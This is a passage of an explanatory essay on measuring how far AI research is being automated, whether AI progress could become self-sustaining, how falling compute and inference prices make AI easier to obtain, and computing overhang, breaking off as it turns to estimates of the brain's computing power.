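The research input in the idea-production equation is usually the number of researchers. That worked while people did all the research. AI systems now write code, run experiments and check results inside the companies that build them, so two laboratories with a thousand researchers each may do very different amounts of research. Headcount becomes a less accurate measure of research effort as research automation increases, meaning that AI systems do more of the work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do.

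Research headcount may not fall as AI takes over research tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could cut staff, but could also hire more, because people become more valuable while the remaining steps still depend on them. Counts of output have also become less meaningful. Programmers made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes to a program) on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is about 14 times the 2025 rate, but few people would claim that software is improving 14 times as fast.

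### What to measure instead

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can still oversee the work. One is the capital share of research spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs of research}}{\text{all research costs, including salaries}} \times 100.$$

If AI systems replace researchers, money moves from salaries to compute and the capital share rises. But the share also rises when a company spends more on training runs, which automates nothing. A company that spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. Spending another $200 million on compute raises the share to 67%, whether the money goes to running AI agents that write code or to a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how they divide their compute as well,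 since a shift towards running AI systems internally is better evidence of automation.

Another proposal is to track how researchers spend their time, using software that classifies what is on their screens. If they moved from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI systems and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation in daily work. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and many employees would dislike it.

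| Metric | Sign of more automation | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Rises | Companies, perhaps reporting to governments in confidence | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Division of compute | More goes to running AI internally | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Researchers' time | More checking, less doing | Companies, using software that outsiders could write | Changes in company priorities also shift it |
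| Research headcount | Falls, though it may rise first | Companies; outsiders can use public profiles | Hiring also depends on funding |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does best | Companies or independent researchers | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | Companies | People misjudge their own speed |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | More actions on the list | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

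Except for the trials, these metrics mostly record automation that has already happened, so they give little warning. They also depend on figures that companies collect about themselves. A company raising money has an incentive to overstate its automation. Chan and colleagues note that a company might instead understate it for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations check or collect the data.

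### Why more data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on research automation for people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. Those with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short in some important areas. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, concluded that it would be hard to tell in advance from evidence which camp is right, because each can explain away the other's best examples.

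The models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think the time saved will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the others are fundamentally different.

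The camps disagree about how automation would affect AI research. Each gain in automation might bring the next one sooner, until AI has made research a thousand times as productive. Or AI might do more and more of the work while each round of research yields less, so that capabilities level off. Progress might also be limited by a few tasks that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes. Finally, further progress might keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, in which case research could become very fast and still depend on them.

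The share of code written by AI could rise under any of the four pictures, so how researchers spend their time is more informative. If they keep taking on kinds of work that did not exist before, the last picture becomes more likely. If the same few human tasks take up a growing share of their time, there is probably a fixed bottleneck. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking these changes in how researchers work inside companies. They found several benchmarks for engineering and a few for running experiments, but none for proposing research ideas or setting a research direction, which they expect to be the hardest tasks to automate.

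### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says that in May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into its production codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't attribute every line Claude wrote and some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

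The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer merged one unit a day in 2024, nearly all of it human-written, that engineer would merge eight in 2026, of which Claude wrote at least 6.4. Claude can have replaced at most the one unit the engineer used to write, so most of its code is extra. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

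Some of the extra work is useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so the fixes did not save the company four years of labor.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work by similar models. Like the count of code, the share can also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people do 100 units of work and Claude leads 35 extra units of this kind, Claude leads 26% of the total although people do as much as before.

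Anthropic has also tested Claude on parts of the research process. At each release, it gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Comparisons with people and earlier models are more informative than the figure alone.

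In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100% meant it did as well as when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

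Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked various models for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models have improved at finding a better next step when a researcher has chosen a poor one, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

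OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI did not give the starting or final figure, so the share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

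### What happens to output

Self-reports are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up people's work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The trial was small, and the result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on very familiar code.

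METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, or withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks. In February 2026 METR reported time savings of 18% for programmers from the original trial and 4% for new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true savings could have been zero, and METR decided to redesign the experiment. As AI tools become more useful, fewer people agree to work without them for comparison, so the tools' effect gets harder to measure.

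Survey estimates are larger. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's work has shown that programmers overestimate such gains.

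Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. So even a large, real increase in coding can have a small effect on what reaches users.

For AI research, the output that matters is the pace of progress. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but METR estimated in its October assessment of the company that recent improvement was roughly twice as fast as before. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true increase could be well short of a doubling. It also doesn't show how much of the extra speed came from AI assistance, since more compute or better data could have had the same effect.

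### Amdahl's law

Large gains on single tasks can produce small gains overall because the other tasks still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If AI does eight weeks' worth of work in a ten-week project ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 weeks. The rest still takes two weeks, so the project finishes in 2.8 weeks, or about 3.6 times as fast. The unchanged part grows from 20% of the schedule to 71%.

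| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula uses the share of the original working time, so Anthropic's 80% of merged code can't be used in it directly. If writing code used to take 30% of a project's time and AI makes all of it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.4 times as fast. The results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang fit the law if coding used to take a little over a third of the time needed for a release. They would also fit if much of the new code was not worth releasing.

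Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers submitted more code and human review became a bottleneck. Claude now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. A bottleneck can therefore move or shrink, whereas the formula treats the slow part as fixed.

Amdahl's law also explains why Chan and colleagues worry that their metrics could miss a sudden change. Suppose AI does 99% of research a thousand times as fast as people did. Because people still do the last 1%, the overall speed-up is only about 91-fold. If AI then learns to do that part equally fast, the speed-up becomes a thousandfold, although the automated share has risen by only one percentage point.

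### When acceleration would sustain itself

A single speed-up, even a large one, doesn't mean that AI research will keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. For that to happen, better AI would have to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

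Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed set of chips and no human researchers. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling requires only three papers and the one after it 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last, because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers.

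Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. With fixed chips and fully automated research,

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next takes about 19 days and the one after it 12. If *r* is 0.7, progress slows, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

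Forethought estimated *r* from the history of human research. It cites an Epoch estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and an estimate of 0.8 for chess programs. After allowing for improvements that such studies leave out, it put *r* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. But over that history, researchers had more and more chips for their experiments. For a fixed amount of hardware, Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes both outcomes. It still considers a self-sustaining acceleration "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

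One objection to Forethought's case is that AI researchers need compute for experiments, so doubling their number may add little if they have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This reply is weaker for methods whose benefit grows with scale, which account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

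The other objection is that training a new model can take months, however quickly its designers think. Forethought answers that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a training run could take a third of the time and still be equivalent to one ten times as large. Training time would then delay an acceleration but not prevent it, as long as the gains continue.

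Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's mixture of people and AI already meets the condition. They multiply three quantities:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times u \times v > 1.$$

The ratio λ/β is the return to research from the idea-production equation. *u* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on Epoch's index, and *v* is the number of points gained each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β to 1, because efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year, and take a value of 6.5 for *v* from Epoch's data. The product of all three then exceeds 1 only if *u* is more than 1/6.5, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

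To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive over that distance, the gain per point would be

$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, when it would have to become twice as productive to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, *u* falls to about 4%.

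The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research input grows threefold, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Anthropic's fourfold gain would then exceed the threshold, but a twofold gain would still fall short. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If productivity rose by only 20% over the first eight points, then reached four times its starting level over the last eight, the recent gain would be 15% per point, right at the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect *u* to be rising.

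A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI might greatly improve one part of the training software while another part, which it cannot improve, limits the overall gain. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", and think AI may become much better at tasks a computer can check while improving more slowly at others.

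The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Forethought assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort, and the loop needs only λ/β to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues put that ratio at exactly 1. On their figures, the loop is too weak today because people and experiments still supply much of the research effort, but full automation would bring it to the borderline.

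A laboratory could test how close AI is to a self-reinforcing loop, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress, by randomly assigning its research teams different amounts of AI labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler substitute, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

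## How cheaper and more plentiful computing makes AI easier

AI researchers, whether people or programs, need compute for their experiments. The old argument holds that enough compute also lets them get by with less insight. Yudkowsky's reason was that a builder can search for a working design without understanding why it works.

### How computing takes the place of insight

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the idea that computing can replace insight. Sutton, a pioneer in using rewards to train programs, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge.

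The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Programs beat Go champions 20 years later, once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

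Sutton's explanation is that computing power changes little during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add knowledge to it. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the added knowledge tends to get in the way because it complicates the method and makes it less able to use the extra power.

Sutton's own examples also show the limits of the lesson. People had to invent the statistical methods that won in speech recognition. Modern image classifiers still have some knowledge of images built in, such as convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture. Computing has replaced a lot of insight into chess and speech sounds but much less insight into how a machine can learn, so Yudkowsky's falling line may level off. Sutton also chose his cases in hindsight and did not count the times when brute force failed.

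Cheaper computing also lets researchers run more experiments. In 2019, $43,000 would have paid for one GPT-2 training run at OpenAI's cost. At the price Andrej Karpathy reached in January 2026, it would pay for about 590. The *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* tracks how fast people can train such a model with Karpathy's nanochat software. In one week, contributors cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, first by using less precise arithmetic and then by processing more text between updates to the parameters. Each change saved about 5%, and hardly anyone would spend $43,000 on a run to look for a saving of that size.

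Sometimes people know a method before they have enough computing power to use it. In the late 1970s, geophysicists looking for oil knew how to model rock in three dimensions from the echoes of small shocks, but their computers could not solve the equations for complicated ground. They worked with two-dimensional slices until about 1982, when three-dimensional modelling became practical. Weather forecasters now run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can take 50 to 100 times as much computing as a single run.

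All of this depends on being able to tell a good result from a bad one. A chess game has a winner, and a forecaster can check tomorrow's temperature. Extra computing helps much less when someone wants a program to have good judgement but has no way to score it.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

The oil and weather examples come from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who tried to measure how much computing had contributed to five fields. For each field they collected records of how well systems performed and how much computing they used, then fitted a straight line:

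$$\text{performance} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{computing power}).$$

The slope *b* is the gain from ten times as much computing. They measure computing's importance by the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation | Yearly growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% | 38% |
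| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% | 95% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them. Each further 242-point gain takes ten times as much computing as the one before, so steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing. This is because each extra turn of looking ahead multiplies the number of positions to check. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and six turns a million.

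The shares of progress attributed to computing are less reliable than they look, because in the weather data the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that improved steadily, such as satellites or the forecasters' equations, would therefore correlate with accuracy almost as well. Thompson and colleagues answer that researchers in these fields have tested the effect directly, for instance by checking whether a forecast improves when it runs for twice as long. Such tests show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the progress. Thompson and colleagues also count the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing as part of computing's contribution.

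In chess, for example, better ideas could have replaced nearly all of the hardware that IBM used to reach Kasparov's level. IBM's supercomputer checked 200 million positions a second. A modern chess program would have played at that level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, several years before IBM's machine did, but nobody had the ideas needed to write one at the time.

The protein-folding and oil rows need more caution. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate computing power. The oil result comes only from BP, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or erratic, and it can't be taken literally. BP's computers became about 200,000 times as powerful between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that the success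 rate with a fixed amount of computing fell by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same period. Regressions often produce impossibly large, opposing estimates like these when they are used to separate the effects of two quantities that rise together.

The overall pattern still holds. In all five fields, people used exponentially more computing to get roughly linear gains. In the two games, where prices are known, falling hardware costs made much of that increase in computing affordable.

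### Cheaper chips or larger budgets

A developer can get more compute because chips become cheaper or because it spends more. Yudkowsky's hacker in a basement benefits from cheaper chips, but not from another developer's billion-dollar budget.

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI calculated it for each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It took the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold, adjusted for the precision of their arithmetic, and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance grew by 49% a year (90% interval: 36 to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024. Most of the growth came over the next year, when price-performance roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

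A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is around 200 times as fast, so performance per dollar grew 49% a year over nine years. An older Epoch AI study of graphics chips found that it grew more slowly, doubling every 2.1 to 2.5 years.

Frontier training compute has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. These figures fit together, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be worked out on a logarithmic scale:

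$$\text{share from cheaper chips} = \frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 5} \approx 25\%.$$

The remaining three-quarters comes from spending. Because chip prices are uncertain, cheaper chips' share could be anywhere from 19 to 31%. That share also varies from year to year. If training compute grew fivefold every year, cheaper chips supplied under 4% of the growth when price-performance was nearly flat and about 43% when it was doubling.

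A developer with a fixed budget would have seven times as much compute after five years, whereas the actual trend gives about 3,000 times as much. Most of the extra money buys more chips for each training run, though runs have also become longer. Spending growth is less certain than compute growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch's data, shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubling each year. However, a new model can't raise the chart's line if nobody outside the company can estimate its cost.

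### Training GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2026

The cost of matching GPT-2 shows how the two kinds of saving combine when the target quality stays the same. Karpathy trained models of GPT-2's quality in 2024 and 2026 and published what he paid. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports the first run, and Willison quotes Karpathy's account of the second.

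| Run | Machine | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100s | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| Karpathy, 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100s | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |

Karpathy used the same kind of machine both times, so the nearly eightfold drop in hours between 2024 and 2026 came from better software and data. Cheaper rental cut the cost by only about another 14%.

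The saving between 2019 and 2024 is harder to divide, because both the machine and the program changed. If better software contributed nothing in those years, hardware would account for a 75-fold saving over the whole period and software for an eightfold one. A more likely split assumes that hardware improved by 49% a year for seven years, or 16-fold:

$$\frac{43{,}000}{73} \approx 590 \approx 16 \times 36.$$

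Software and data then cut the cost of training by a factor of 36. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 44% of the saving and software and data for 56%. This split is rough because the 49% refers to the purchase price of chips, and Karpathy rented his. Some of the software gains, such as those from less precise arithmetic, also depend on newer chips.

These rates let us estimate how soon a hobbyist could afford to train a given frontier model. Suppose training costs $300 million and the hobbyist has $30,000, a ten-thousandth of that. Cheaper chips alone would bring the cost down to $30,000 in about 23 years. If the cost fell 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, it would take ten years. If methods improve threefold a year, the usual estimate for language models, and chips also get cheaper, it would take about six. The hobbyist would also need the training data and know-how, which don't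 necessarily get cheaper at the same rate. So the trend Yudkowsky feared in 2001 is real, but it would be slow if it depended only on cheaper chips.

### What it costs to use a fixed capability

Most people who want a capability don't need to train a model, because they can pay to use one or download one whose parameters the developer has released. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell each year. They calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

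| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall with all models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Practice problems for AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The last interval extends below 1, so the price of software repairs may not have fallen. Prices fell faster for harder work. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

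Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published parameters to separate technical progress from competition between sellers. Anyone can run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs. For these models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year, or about 3.2-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware. Cheaper hardware therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the fall, about the same as its share of the growth in training compute.

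Meanwhile, running the best model became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. The price of a fixed level of performance can fall while the best performance gets more expensive, because the newest models do far more computing for each answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its strongest setting on one set of puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond among the best-value models was about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant.

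*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number per model and compared the prices of equally capable models from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (interval 10 to 59%). He concluded that the data "do not establish" a decline in the price per completed task, which accounts for the extra tokens that some models use.

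The two studies track different prices. Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value models, whereas Zhu averages over the models on sale, weighting them equally regardless of how much they are used. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, he found that prices per token fell sevenfold a year, or about 22-fold when he gave heavily used models more weight. The studies also cover different periods. In Zhu's index, the whole decline came in 2025, mostly in months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared, and prices then stayed roughly flat until July 2026.

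His estimate also depends on how he handles uncertainty about each model's capability. The method he chose in advance tends to understate how much buyers pay for extra capability, and therefore how fast prices fall. With other methods, the estimated fall is up to 59% a year. That is still less than a 2.5-fold reduction, so the treatment of uncertainty doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

The result for completed tasks is weaker evidence than the result for tokens. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated from 87 best-value models that the cost of completing tasks falls 13-fold a year. Zhu's data cover only 14 of those models, and he says he can't test the estimate.

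The faster rates are more relevant to whether AI gets easier to obtain, because someone who wants a particular capability can pick the cheapest model that has it. However, both studies use list prices, which can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit or sells at a loss. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also uses list prices for the 600-fold drop it reports, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025.

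### Waiting for ideas

Many people have thought that AI depends on new ideas, and that faster machines make little difference until somebody has the right one. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a paper from Yudkowsky's own institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that Moore's Law would not solve it. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's falling line of 2001, which could keep falling and still be out of anyone's reach.

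The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Sandberg gave some evidence for this view the same year in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, yet machines had not become anything like a billion times more intelligent. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

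Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a similar case today. He argues that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves and cannot learn enough about that from text. If he is right, human-level intelligence has an infinite *K* under present methods, and cheaper chips help only by making it easier to search for better methods.

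There are smaller examples of compute failing to replace a better method. Epoch AI, replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that further training with rewards lets models do tasks they could not have done before, however much compute they used to answer. But that training takes a lot of compute, so the example shows only that compute used for answering can't always replace compute used for training.

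Developments since 2010 count against the strong form of this view. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and language models based on a 2017 design have gained abilities that few people expected. The weaker form has held up better, because the 2017 design was itself an idea. Its advantage over the older design seems to grow with compute, so neither the idea nor the machines would have been enough alone.

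Another reply to the old argument is that computing is no longer plentiful. A buyer in 2025 still paid about $26,000 for an H100, only 13% less than in 2023, and Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled roughly every year and a half since the mid-2000s, but the size and speed of their memory have doubled every 3.3 years at best. Chips sit idle when memory can't supply data fast enough, so price-performance figures based on peak speed overstate what a dollar buys.

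Growth in the supply of AI chips has also slowed. The computing power of chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown 2.5-fold a year. If supply keeps growing at that rate and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new chips will double each year. A developer that now uses 1% of a year's new chips for one run would need all of them in under seven years, unless it ran the chips for longer. Frontier training compute therefore can't keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. Slower growth would hold back the leading developers, but it would have less effect on the cost of existing capabilities, which is falling mostly because of better methods.

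### Computing overhang

If a lack of ideas limits AI progress while chips keep improving, a computing overhang can build up. This is a stock of cheap computing that a new method can use immediately. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that such a "glut of hardware" would let people run many copies of a new AI at high speed.

Sandberg concluded from this that the later AI arrives, the more abrupt the change will be. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as somebody can just afford to run it. Little computing is left for more copies, so the AI's influence grows only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware passed the necessary level long before, so the owner can run many copies as soon as the program works.

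Suppose running one such AI takes $10 million worth of chips when machines first become fast enough, and a project has $100 million. If the software is ready then, the project can run ten copies. If the software comes ten years later and price-performance has grown by 49% a year, the project can run about 540 for the same money. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently that AI could come late but change things smoothly. Societies would also be less prepared for a late arrival, since a long run of disappointing results would have persuaded most people that AI was not about to arrive. The same reasoning lies behind a common objection to pausing AI research while chips keep improving.

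The argument requires the missing software to arrive nearly all at once. If it arrives in pieces, people use the available hardware for each partial success and no large surplus forms. Language models have developed more in this piecemeal way, with developers spending as much on each generation as they could raise. The stock of chips also depends on the software. Companies have bought AI chips on today's scale because AI is useful enough to justify the expense, and they would have bought far fewer during a long wait for ideas. Ordinary progress in chips would still have added to the surplus, but more slowly.

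Even so, a sudden improvement in methods could turn today's fully used chips into an overhang. If someone found a way to run an existing model with a hundredth of the compute, the same chips could run a hundred times as many copies.

Present-day AI also has a kind of overhang that Sandberg doesn't account for, because training a model takes much more compute than running it. In the earlier example, the 10,000 chips that train a model in about a week could then generate up to 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies producing 50 tokens a second each. Limited memory would make the real number lower, perhaps much lower. But a developer with barely enough chips to train the model could still run many copies as soon as training ended, so even an AI that arrives early, while hardware is the bottleneck, could bring more abrupt change than Sandberg expected.

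## Whether understanding the brain makes AI easier

The size of a computing overhang depends on how much computing a human-level AI needs, and the human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. The old argument's fourth premise is that knowing more about the brain makes AI easier to build. Researchers could measure how much computing a brain does, so that AI builders know how much to buy. They could find design ideas in the brain that also work in machines. Or they could copy a brain in enough detail that the copy thinks, even if nobody understands why. Success at one would not guarantee success at the others.

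### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The human retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points, and to detect edges and motion at every point. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

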